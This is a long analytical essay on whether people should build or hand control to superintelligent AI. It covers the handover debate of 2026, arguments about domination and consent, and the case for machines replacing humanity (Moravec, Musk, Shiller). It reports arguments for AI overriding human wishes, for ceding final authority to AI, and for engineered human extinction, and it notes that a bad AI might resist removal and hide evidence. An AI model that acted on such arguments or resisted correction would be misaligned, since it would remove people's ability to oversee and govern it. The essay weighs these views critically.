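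The comparison with God also makes the machine look better than it should. Luck's God is perfectly good, while a friendly superintelligence is only generally well disposed toward people and might have some goals that conflict with theirs. Swinburne's reasoning can't show that the machine would be perfectly good, because it assumes that anyone who knows what is best and thinks clearly will do it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention Luck's paper in a footnote to a similar idea, that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. They object that philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would arrive at the same moral views, and that a machine might recognize the right values and still not act on them.

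Building a machine also differs from hoping that God exists, because no person would have decided to put God in charge. If a company built a superintelligence that nobody could resist, a few people would have made that decision for everyone, including those who would have refused.

### Luck's two futures

Luck thinks people should not want to be completely free. To show why, he imagines two futures that differ in one respect. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to create technologies that transform human life. People become decadent, although the machine tries to prevent it. They grow afraid that somebody will take their luxuries, so they decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or might soon build one.

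Luck compares two futures. In the first, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack before it begins. People are dominated only in the second future, where the machine can stop them, but Luck thinks that future is clearly better.

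Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, the most freedom they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons. The machine would have to count the loss of freedom as a harm. For example, he says it would be wrong to interfere with a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

People already stop one another from doing great wrong without giving anyone unlimited power. A court can take the child away from the second parent, and the parent can appeal. On Pettit's view, the court doesn't have to dominate anyone. Luck's story is harder because nearly all of humanity has become corrupt. The voters and judges who should prevent the attack would support it, so only a power that people did not control could stop them.

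But a machine could help prevent the attack without ruling anyone, by refusing to design the weapons or plan the war. A person who refuses to help with a crime does not dominate the criminal, and the humans in Luck's story might be unable to conquer the galaxy without the machine's help. Refusal would not be enough if they already had the weapons, so it cannot replace every use of force, but it could prevent some atrocities without giving the machine the power that worries Sparrow.

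The machine in Luck's story protects others from human aggression, and it would need a different justification to stop people from eating badly or marrying the wrong person. Luck would let it interfere only for the right reasons, but a machine powerful enough to stop a war against the rest of the galaxy could also interfere in marriages, and people would have no way to prevent that.

### Parents and children

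Luck supports his view with the example of parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children. She thinks removing that power completely would damage children's more important interest in good care, including a close relationship with the people who raise them. She still wants the arrangement that dominates children least.

Luck uses the example of children only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. He does not claim that adults are like children, who he says are vulnerable in ways adults are not. He notes that someone could argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself, but he does not make that argument.

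Rendall and colleagues write that people trying to control a determined superintelligence would be like small children trying to control an adult. The gap in ability might be that wide, but the comparison is about who would win, not who ought to be in charge. Parents may overrule a four-year-old because she does not understand that bleach is poisonous, not simply because they are cleverer. A surgeon's brilliance does not give her the right to run her neighbor's life. Adults who understand their own lives well enough to run them do not lose that ability when someone builds a cleverer machine.

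A good reply is that how much people need to understand depends on what they can do, and future technology might let any adult create a deadly virus at home. Adults might then be as dangerous to one another as four-year-olds with matches. This would be a reason to restrict the technology, and perhaps to give a machine some power to enforce the restriction, but parents have much wider powers than that.

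The comparison with parents is weaker in other ways too:

- Childhood ends, and good parents prepare their children to manage without them. People might never catch up with a superintelligence, and the gap could keep growing.
- Other adults can step in if parents abuse their power. Nobody would be able to step in against a superintelligence.
- Children cannot survive without someone to look after them, but adults already live without a superintelligence.

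Adults can manage without a superintelligence, which is a particular problem for Luck's use of Gheaus. Gheaus's standard allows only as much domination as good care requires, and at present adults don't need care from a machine. That could change if, as Krook fears, people relied on machines for so long that they lost the skills to look after themselves. They would then need care as children do, but only because they had relied on the machines.

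### Whether the odds matter

Luck says Sparrow's argument is important because it could let people decide whether to build superintelligence without estimating the risks. He compares the decision to boarding a plane. People normally fly even though the plane might crash, because a crash is unlikely and they want to reach their destination. But if the best possible outcome were that hijackers seized the plane and released everyone after a few traumatic days, people could decide not to board without knowing the chance of a crash.

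Suppose, for illustration, that staying at home is worth 50, a crash is worth 0, and the best outcome of the flight is worth 40. The flight is not worth taking whatever the probabilities, because its average value can't exceed 40. But if the best outcome were worth 80, a passenger who considered only average value would board if the chance of that outcome were above 62.5%, because 0.625 × 80 is 50.

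Domination makes the best outcome of building superintelligence worse, but we still don't know whether that outcome would be worth 40 or 80. A machine might dominate people while curing most diseases and preventing nuclear war. Sparrow might still rate this outcome below staying at home, but someone dying of cancer might not. Luck also assumes that staying at home is no worse than flying. If another country were about to build a more dangerous machine anyway, refusing to build one would not keep things as they are.

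The argument also assumes that becoming pets is the best people could do. If developers could build very capable machines that people could still overrule, the best outcome would include both the cures and freedom. Sparrow therefore gives people a strong reason to prefer machines they can control, and to demand a great deal in return for giving up that control, but he does not show that they should refuse to give it up whatever they are offered.

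### Obsolescence without a master

A machine does not dominate people just by being better at their jobs. Accounting software made the retired bookkeeper obsolete at her trade, but it has no power over her. In 1970, Darrach similarly separated being surpassed by machines from being controlled by them. After describing the danger that computers would take control, he wrote that even without such a catastrophe, a machine more intelligent than people would damage their sense of their own worth.

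People can also be dominated while they are useful, as slaves are. A superintelligence that nobody could resist would dominate people as soon as it acquired that power, even if they all still had jobs.

Obsolescence takes away some of people's antipower, such as the power to strike. A basic income could restore a little of it, and Hamilton notes that Pettit's theory has been used to argue for one. Someone with a secure income does not have to put up with a bullying boss. But if the government could cut off her payments whenever it liked, she would be in the government's power instead of her boss's.

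People might also lose control gradually to many companies and AI systems, none of which is in charge. On Pettit's account this may not be domination, because a dominator has to be an agent, and an economy is not one. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) describes the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's different view, that laws and customs can dominate people by giving them a lower standing than others. Her account would cover gradual disempowerment better, though people can be powerless in such an economy whichever definition is right.

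### Firms and states that own AI

Some philosophers think that AI already helps companies dominate people. Jonne Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, gives three reasons. Developers and the organizations that use their systems make decisions that affect everyone else. The systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold those organizations to account. And existing social arrangements strengthen the developers while making it harder for others to challenge them.

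Hamilton applies the idea to advertising and social media. He imagines a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser so that ring advertisements won't appear on other devices and ruin the surprise. The advertising system changes his behavior even if it never shows him an advertisement. This is a rather weak example, though, because Pettit counts interference as unjust only when it is a more or less deliberate attempt to worsen someone's choices, and advertisers don't intend to ruin the surprise.

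*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* gives a stronger example, arguing that the software behind ride-hailing and food delivery can help owners and managers dominate workers. A driver might suddenly get fewer orders, not know why, and have nobody to appeal to. Like the tenant who laughs at the landlord's jokes, a driver who needs the money may accept every job the app offers for fear of what will happen if she refuses one.

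States could use AI to make people more free or less free. Sparks and Jayaram argue that automation can make people freer by reducing the discretion of officials. A police officer who can search anyone he finds suspicious has power over everyone he meets, whereas drivers don't need to win the favor of a traffic camera. They think an automated system cannot dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. But they accept that it may pass on the will of the people behind it, as when a bank uses software to refuse loans and customers can neither influence the rules nor challenge the decisions. They want citizens' representatives to introduce the state's systems, and citizens to be able to contest the results.

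Their claim that machines have no will is reasonable for traffic cameras, but it would not cover a superintelligence that pursued its own goals. If a superintelligence did only what its owners told it, the owners would have the power instead. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that control of such a machine would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree. Even an ordinary AI assistant could give its makers some power of this kind. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) imagines one that refuses to buy its user meat because of the values its developers chose. Whether this amounts to coercion depends on the circumstances, such as whether the user could switch to a different assistant or walk to a butcher.

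Sparrow suspects that researchers have overlooked how much unchecked power matters because of who funds them. Technology billionaires have funded some of the best-known organizations working on friendly AI, and he thinks an argument against unaccountable power would call the funders' position into question. The funding may help explain what the organizations study, but it is not evidence that they are wrong about the danger of hostile AI.

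Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, and companies now dominate people far less than a superintelligence would. Users can delete their accounts, drivers can organize, and governments can fine a company or break it up. Hamilton warns that regulators struggle with companies that operate in many countries and change their products quickly. But a legislature could still give drivers the right to an explanation and an appeal, and courts could enforce it. Courts could enforce the same right against a superintelligence only if it chose to obey them.

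## Should people hand control to machines that would govern better?

Sparrow and Luck ask how people would fare under a machine that already had power over them. In the autumn of 2026, essayists, researchers and the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should give a machine that power. They used the word "handover" to mean humans deliberately giving AI the final say over their society's direction. A handover differs from a takeover because nobody seizes power, and from a gradual loss of control because people know what they are giving up.

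### Alexander's case for handover

The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates two views that critics tend to treat as one. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think AI in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds the second view plausible, provided the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people want it to.

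He treats the state as a provider of services, and machines can take over services. Suppose a town replaces the clerks in its tax office with software that makes fewer mistakes. Most residents lose nothing they cared about. If the town government is only a collection of such services, it is hard to see why software shouldn't replace the mayor too.

But somebody also has to decide whether the town spends its money on a library or a bus route, and there may be no correct answer for a smarter machine to find. Residents who dislike the town's government also can't just switch to another one, as a customer can change suppliers, but have to vote it out or move. Alexander's comparison therefore works well for running the tax office but less well for setting tax rates.

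Alexander describes five possible arrangements, which Parekh lists on a scale that starts from today's human government: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalism is the doctrine of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army later removed several elected governments in the name of protecting that doctrine. A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. The first four names suggest an AI that guards a constitution, one that holds an office, several that deliberate together, and one that keeps the peace but otherwise leaves people alone.

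The fifth arrangement has no such limits. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would prompt it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reads him as favoring this arrangement.

An AI with a small role may still be very hard to remove. A president, human or artificial, can have a four-year term, but a night watchman strong enough to stop every war would be as hard to resist as the machine in Luck's story. People who chose the fourth arrangement because it sounded modest might unintentionally make the fifth possible too.

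### *AI 2040*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a long scenario that Teslo considers the most concrete account of handover. The scenario is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier *AI 2027*, which ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, discusses it in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each can verify the other's compliance. People use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, and they keep the whole process reversible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think anyone can prevent superintelligence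 altogether, but it does think people can slow it down until the world is ready.

Alexander's fifth arrangement begins only after people have satisfied themselves that the AI is aligned, but it doesn't explain how they would get the time to find out. *AI 2040* proposes a way. Alexander supports the plan and introduced it to his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), so his defense of handover should not be read as an argument for rushing it.

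Even the slow version would make most people economically obsolete. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, several years before superintelligence exists. The plan needs voters to hold their governments accountable and be able to reverse course during those years, when they would have the least bargaining power because they could not threaten to strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence under these conditions.

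### How many people favor it

Teslo, a scientist and writer, estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. The estimate is her impression from conversations in San Francisco, where she had lived for three weeks when she published her essay. Williams (2026) repeats the figure in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, but that does not make it more reliable.

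The figure also combines people who want a handover with people who have given up on avoiding it. Someone building AI at a large company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was "still much better than what I actually fear most", that everyone might die. Many of the people she met put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Elon Musk seems to have moved in the same direction. Parekh reports that in 2015 Musk feared people would end up as AI's pet Labrador, and that this year he accepted it.

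Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Other founders of AI companies have praised Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a civilization without scarcity and people live well in their care. Their praise is weak evidence that they want to live under such a government, though Musk calls the novels the best picture of a future with AI.

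Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public. Opinion polls mostly measure other things, such as worry about AI or opposition to data centers. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. A person could give that answer and still accept a benevolent AI government after such proof. But the poll suggests that a company that developed superhuman AI now would be acting against the wishes of most Americans.

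### Consent and self-determination

Teslo objects to handing over control even if the machine turns out to be kind, because people would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilization. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. She also notes that the people planning this future have hardly any good answer to how humans might stay useful to one another.

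In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) attacks the idea that any single power could act for everyone. He sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills struggling for control, so nobody has one settled set of wishes that a machine could discover and carry out. In his view, a permanent peace between these wills would leave some of them as permanent losers, who would be right to reject it, and he wants it on record that "I do not consent".

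Governments already decide against some people's wishes. A voter who wanted the library accepts the bus route partly because she can campaign again next year. Giving an AI the final say would make her loss permanent, which is why Zhou's argument is strong. The argument is much weaker against an AI that runs the buses under a council she can vote out.

Zhou also claims that everybody who seeks power puts their own interests first, whatever they say. This is a reasonable rule for judging politicians, but it may not hold for an AI, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows a machine to want nothing for itself. A small minority that loses every election might get fairer treatment from such a machine than from its neighbors. But the minority would have to know that the machine really wanted nothing for itself before relying on it, and would have no remedy if that belief was wrong.

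In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Garrison Lovely (2026) applies the complaint about consent to an earlier stage, saying that nobody voted for machines that would replace people and that nobody would if given the chance. The lack of a vote would also count against cars and the internet. People usually let companies sell new products and then ask legislators to deal with the results. That works only if the legislators remain in charge, so handing over the government needs consent in advance, which selling cars did not.

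### Amodei's denial

On November 25, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that executives at rival companies objected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

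Amodei added that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that does particular tasks with little supervision, such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software. He generally accepts the second kind, but wants limits on its use to build better AI. He repeated Anthropic's position that it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next leading model without real human oversight and understanding.

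He doesn't want to maximize automation elsewhere either. In a second Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *谁说人类该向AI交权？* (2026), he says some uses of AI may have to slow down or pause to protect jobs, and that people may want to take part in some activities AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters to them. He has also accused his rivals of using human control as a slogan while selling products that automated just as much as his.

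Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's essays, and that other leaders at Anthropic have expressed that support much more explicitly. Critics also point to an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) defends Amodei and finds the denial consistent with all his other public statements. Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the whole company had approved it. He also mocks the charge that Anthropic wants to give AI "some" decision-making power, since his own copy of Claude was making decisions about his code as he wrote.

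Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound in clear cases, such as a self-driving car that takes its passenger where she asked to go. The distinction is harder to maintain when an AI advises a minister or does research that determines how the next AI will behave. Anthropic estimates that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research and development in August. A company could therefore hand over its most important decisions long before any government considered doing so.

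In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, describes full deference as a handover in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research, a safety organization, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated. Such reports would at least let outsiders see a handover coming.

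### From better decisions to the right to decide

Even if a machine would make better decisions than any elected government, it does not follow that the machine should have the final say. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls this inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A family might be wise to follow a financial adviser's recommendations, but that does not entitle her to empty their bank account and invest the money as she thinks best.

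Making better decisions doesn't by itself give a machine the authority to govern. Someone who favors handing over control must also argue that people can verify the machine's good intentions and have agreed to its rule by a fair procedure. Most people would also want to be able to take control back if they were wrong about the machine's intentions or changed their minds about being ruled by it.

It is hard to verify that a machine governs better because governing, unlike chess, has no score that shows who did better. If an AI raises the pension age, people may not know for thirty years whether it was wise, and they may still disagree about whether it was fair. Redwood Research describes the general problem as getting AI to do its honest best on open-ended tasks that are extremely hard to check. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish an AI's benevolence. Alexander's condition that people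 "determine to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned also leaves open who "we" are, since Anthropic's engineers might be satisfied of something that a farmer in Kenya cannot check.

People would also have to decide whether the AI should keep their current moral views or develop its own. A writer at Forethought, a research organization, worries that AI would lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans. A perfectly obedient machine that took power in 1700 might still be enforcing slavery. The writer therefore argues that if people hand over control at all, it should be to AI that thinks carefully about moral questions and acts on its conclusions, even when these differ a good deal from current practice. This might avoid a terrible mistake, but it makes verification and consent harder. People would be approving a government whose future moral views they could not predict, and if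 it reached a conclusion that horrified them, they would have trouble telling whether it had made a moral discovery or malfunctioned.

Whether people have consented to a handover depends largely on who makes it. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers handovers by a government, a coalition of governments or humanity as a whole. A company that handed over the running of the world would be deciding for billions of people who had no say. A government could hold a referendum, but its voters could not consent for people in other countries, and a worldwide vote would still leave out everyone not yet born. Ordinary laws also bind future people, who can repeal them, but a handover that nobody could undo would need a much better justification than a bare majority in a single vote.

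Suppose that, over the next ten decades, human government would be worth 6 points a decade, government by a good AI 10, and government by a bad AI nothing. A handover that people could not reverse would yield 100 points if the AI were good and 0 if it were bad, compared with 60 under human government. On this rough calculation, the permanent handover has the higher expected value only if the chance that the AI is good exceeds 60%.

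Now suppose that people find out after one decade and can return to human government. A bad AI then costs them only the first decade, and they still get 54 from the other nine. If *p* is the chance that the AI is good, handover is better when

100*p* + 54(1 − *p*) > 60

which is true for any *p* above about 13%.

| Can people remove a bad AI after ten years? | How likely the AI must be to be good |
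|---|---|
| Never | More than 60% |
| Half the time | More than 45% |
| Always | More than 13% |

The last row is too optimistic, because a bad AI is the one most likely to resist removal. It might also hide the evidence that it needed to be removed. A country that wanted to be able to take back control would have to keep training judges, officials and engineers who could work without the AI, and keep the physical means to switch it off. This would cost money, and a government under competitive pressure would be tempted to cut the spending.

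The calculation also gives no weight to self-determination. For Teslo and Zhou, ten decades of being governed well by machines could be worth less than the 60 points from humans governing themselves imperfectly, even if everyone were healthier under the machines.

All this counts heavily against Alexander's fifth arrangement and much less against a narrow, temporary one. A city could let an AI set its bus fares for two years and then vote on whether to continue. Voters could compare the fares and queues with those of earlier years, and the city would still have a council that could take over again.

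### Whether superintelligence leaves another option

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, dislikes handover but thinks that once superintelligence exists, every alternative he has seen would either involve something worse or soon fail. He says that people who insist humans will stay in charge of far more capable machines have not explained how. He concludes that the only alternative less doomed than handover is not to build superintelligence.

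Several researchers disagree. Jan Leike, who works on alignment, rejects the policy writer Dean Ball's description of handover as "the silent consensus". The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people could use aligned, closely monitored AI to stay ahead of any misaligned AI and keep the misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that people will not manage this on the present path and that they would need to cap the rate of progress, but he does not know a good way to set or enforce a cap.

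Barak and Mowshowitz both think that control depends on AI not improving too fast, but they disagree about whether people could safely let it keep improving more slowly. Barak's plan fails if nobody can enforce a cap, but then it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a ban either. Mowshowitz's alternative is therefore possible only if companies and governments can agree to stop, which requires the same cooperation that he doubts in other people's plans.

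Parekh expects billions of AI systems to work for eight billion people, rather than one or two machines controlling everything. This would suit Zhou's preference for many competing wills. But people could still be left powerless if the systems dealt mostly with one another, as in the production web that Critch and Russell describe.

### The claim that automation is inevitable

Many people who build AI say they have no choice. The man who told Teslo about his fears also said that "we cannot stop" superintelligence. She reports that some in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop by themselves.

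Mechanize, the company founded by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, defends a general version of this claim. In a post quoted in Drago's *Technocalvinism*, it declares that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical limits and economic incentives. It points out that isolated societies often invent the same things, and that the Spanish found that the Aztecs, too, had irrigation, currency and cities built on grids. It argues that AI that replaces workers entirely will be more useful than AI that assists them, so somebody will build it, and a country that refuses to use it will fall behind. The company concludes that people can choose only whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

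Luke Drago, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, compares the idea that the result is already fixed to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never hitched them to carts. More recently, governments and investors supported renewable energy for years while it was uncompetitive, and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. Drago also notes that Mechanize is trying hard to recruit talented people, which would be unnecessary if the result were fixed.

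The Aztecs left the wheel unused, which shows that societies can forgo a useful invention, but no neighbor was using it against them. Renewable energy is a better example of steering technology, although it succeeded by becoming a good substitute for fossil fuels. Drago hopes that AI designed to assist workers will likewise become a good substitute for AI that replaces them, because people will pay for tools that keep them employed. He admits that this market is strongest now, while ordinary people still have money to spend. If automation pushed too many of them out of the economy first, assistive AI would lose its customers.

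Mechanize relies more on the example of nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Yet only nine countries have them today, and many others could have built them but chose not to. Mechanize also accepts that people may be able to delay or regulate a decisive technology, though not forgo it forever, and a delay is what most opponents of the race are asking for. Ten extra years would be enough for the plan in *AI 2040*.

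Sparrow warns against "naive inevitabilism", the assumption that a technology will come whatever people decide. This belief can be self-fulfilling, since an engineer who thinks her resignation would change nothing may stay and help. But some people have good reasons for calling the race hard to stop. Danaher points out that regulators face the same competitive pressure as the companies they regulate. A country that restricts AI may lose investment and military strength to one that doesn't. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" similarly says that organizations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals were.

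This pressure puts a country that holds back alone at a disadvantage, but countries can still hold back together, as the limits on working hours showed. Even if machines did every job, that would not determine who governs, just as migrants do most of the work in Qatar but do not govern it.

The usual reason for handing over control quickly is also competition, since people might otherwise be too slow to deal with a rival's dangerous AI. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that progress might slow down after the handoff, perhaps within weeks, because an AI aligned with human values would see how dangerous the pace was. If slowing down would be a wise machine's first decision, people could make that decision themselves without giving up control. Whether people or the machine made it, their rivals would need to slow down too.

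### Pauses and official commitments

In his post *Against SURA*, Alexander argued against one way of slowing down, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), which advises people who think their AI company is reckless to leave it and warn the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But Alexander also wants to keep a Plan C available, in which the more careful companies race ahead, build dangerous AI before anyone else, and use their lead to make it safer before they release it.

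Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who openly want their own side to dominate. In both cases, the good side accelerates so that the bad side won't get there first. But every company can describe itself as the careful one. If three companies all follow Plan C, each gives the others a reason to go faster, and the lead that was meant to allow time for safety work disappears.

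A company can pause without giving up its lead for good. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) describes a pause in which a company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if other companies don't follow. If a company with a six-month lead pauses for two months, at worst it still has a four-month lead, some extra safety research and better evidence about whether its rivals would cooperate. Irving adds that it may be harder to get companies to agree to pause if others do than to get one company to pause unconditionally, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions.

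Anthropic has now taken a small step of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The delay is some evidence against strict inevitability, because it shows that a leading company can choose to wait, but it would take a great many such delays to add up to the decade in *AI 2040*.

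Amodei's proposals for governments would do more. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* summarizes the first part of his essay, in which he suggests slowing Chinese developers through chip export controls and tighter security, while also seeking a deal with China. The deal would ban some dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, require tests before release, and set a speed limit on the use of AI to develop AI. Trying to slow Chinese developers could make a deal harder to reach, since China might be less willing to sign an agreement with a country that was trying to hold it back. It could also make a deal easier to reach if China saw the agreement as a way to get the controls lifted.

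The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. These two conditions correspond closely to verification and consent. Steve Wozniak, who had once hoped to be a family pet to intelligent machines, signed the statement.

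On November 30, 2026, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The compact is so far a proposal, and its effect will depend on whether the United States and China join and on how violations would be detected.

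A handoverist could object that the word "always" takes a choice away from future voters who might have good reason to trust a machine. But those voters could still repeal the compact, whereas they could not undo an earlier generation's decision to hand over the final say for good.

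## Would it be bad if machines replaced humanity altogether?

After a handover, humans would live on under a government of machines. Some writers think that humans might instead die out and leave the world to machines, and that this could be good. Defending this view requires showing more than that machines will surpass people, because a surpassed species can survive. For example, there are still millions of horses even though cars are much faster.

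### From "mind children" to the "biological bootloader"

The best-known early version of the idea is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to grow out of human culture and learn human skills. The Futurist (1999) quotes him calling them "children of our minds".

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. The first would have the brainpower of a reptile. The fourth, in the 2030s, would reason like humans and design its own successors. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

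In Moravec's forecast, people stop being useful long before anything replaces them. Robots take over the jobs. Governments tax the robots' companies and gradually lower the retirement age until nearly everyone has a pension from birth. The retired humans keep the vote and design the robots to enjoy serving them.

In *Superhumanism*, Moravec told the writer Charles Platt that the threat to humans would come later, from unsupervised machines in space. A company might move its research there and then go bankrupt, leaving its machines to compete and evolve. Moravec expected machine evolution to end humanity in its present form, and he welcomed this. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

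Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly held a similar view. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's account of a debate between Page and Elon Musk. In that account, Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

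Musk's account is harsher. In April 2026, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Page had called him a "speciesist" in 2015 (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word meant that Musk cared more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI (Axios, 2026, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*). Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Emirates 24/7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*).

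This is only Musk's side of the quarrel, and showing that he had founded OpenAI out of concern for safety helped his case. In Tegmark's account, Page expects a good outcome but doesn't say he would accept human extinction.

Musk has since used similar language, comparing humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer and loads its main software. In a 2014 post quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. By April 2025, he thought it increasingly appeared that they were. On October 5, 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

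In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres writes that many readers took Elon Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thought Musk was describing a successor species. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (International Business Times UK, 2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk recast his old warning but was still concerned about safety.

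Musk has compared humans to a bootloader, which has nothing left to do once the computer is running. In 2024, he also suggested that biological intelligence could be a "backstop" in case silicon proved too brittle, but a backstop is worth keeping only while something might fail. Neither comparison gives a reason to keep humans beyond their usefulness to machines. However, Musk did not write that humans should die out, and machines could travel to the stars while people stayed on Earth.

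### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives a much more careful argument. It has four main premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
2. They will be able to leave out human flaws such as aging, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
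3. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so at a comparatively low cost to themselves, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support humans could support better artificial lives.

Shiller concludes that once artificial lives are significantly better than human ones and use resources more efficiently, people should engineer humanity's extinction to make room for them.

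Shiller supports the third premise with the example of global warming. Suppose one generation burns so much coal that people suffer two centuries later. Burning the coal also changes who meets whom and has children, so the people who suffer would not otherwise have existed. Most people still think burning it is wrong. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, rather than in making particular people worse off. By his reasoning, people who refuse to create happier successors would be making the same choice.

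Someone might reply that causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit. Shiller answers that if only harms to future people counted, almost any policy that affects the far future would be forbidden, since nearly all of them have some bad effects. This shows that benefits must count for something, but they could still count for less than harms, and too little to justify ending humanity.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Under his proposal, each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls this the "good and decent thing" to do but leaves open whether it is a duty, and he would not stop anyone from having children.

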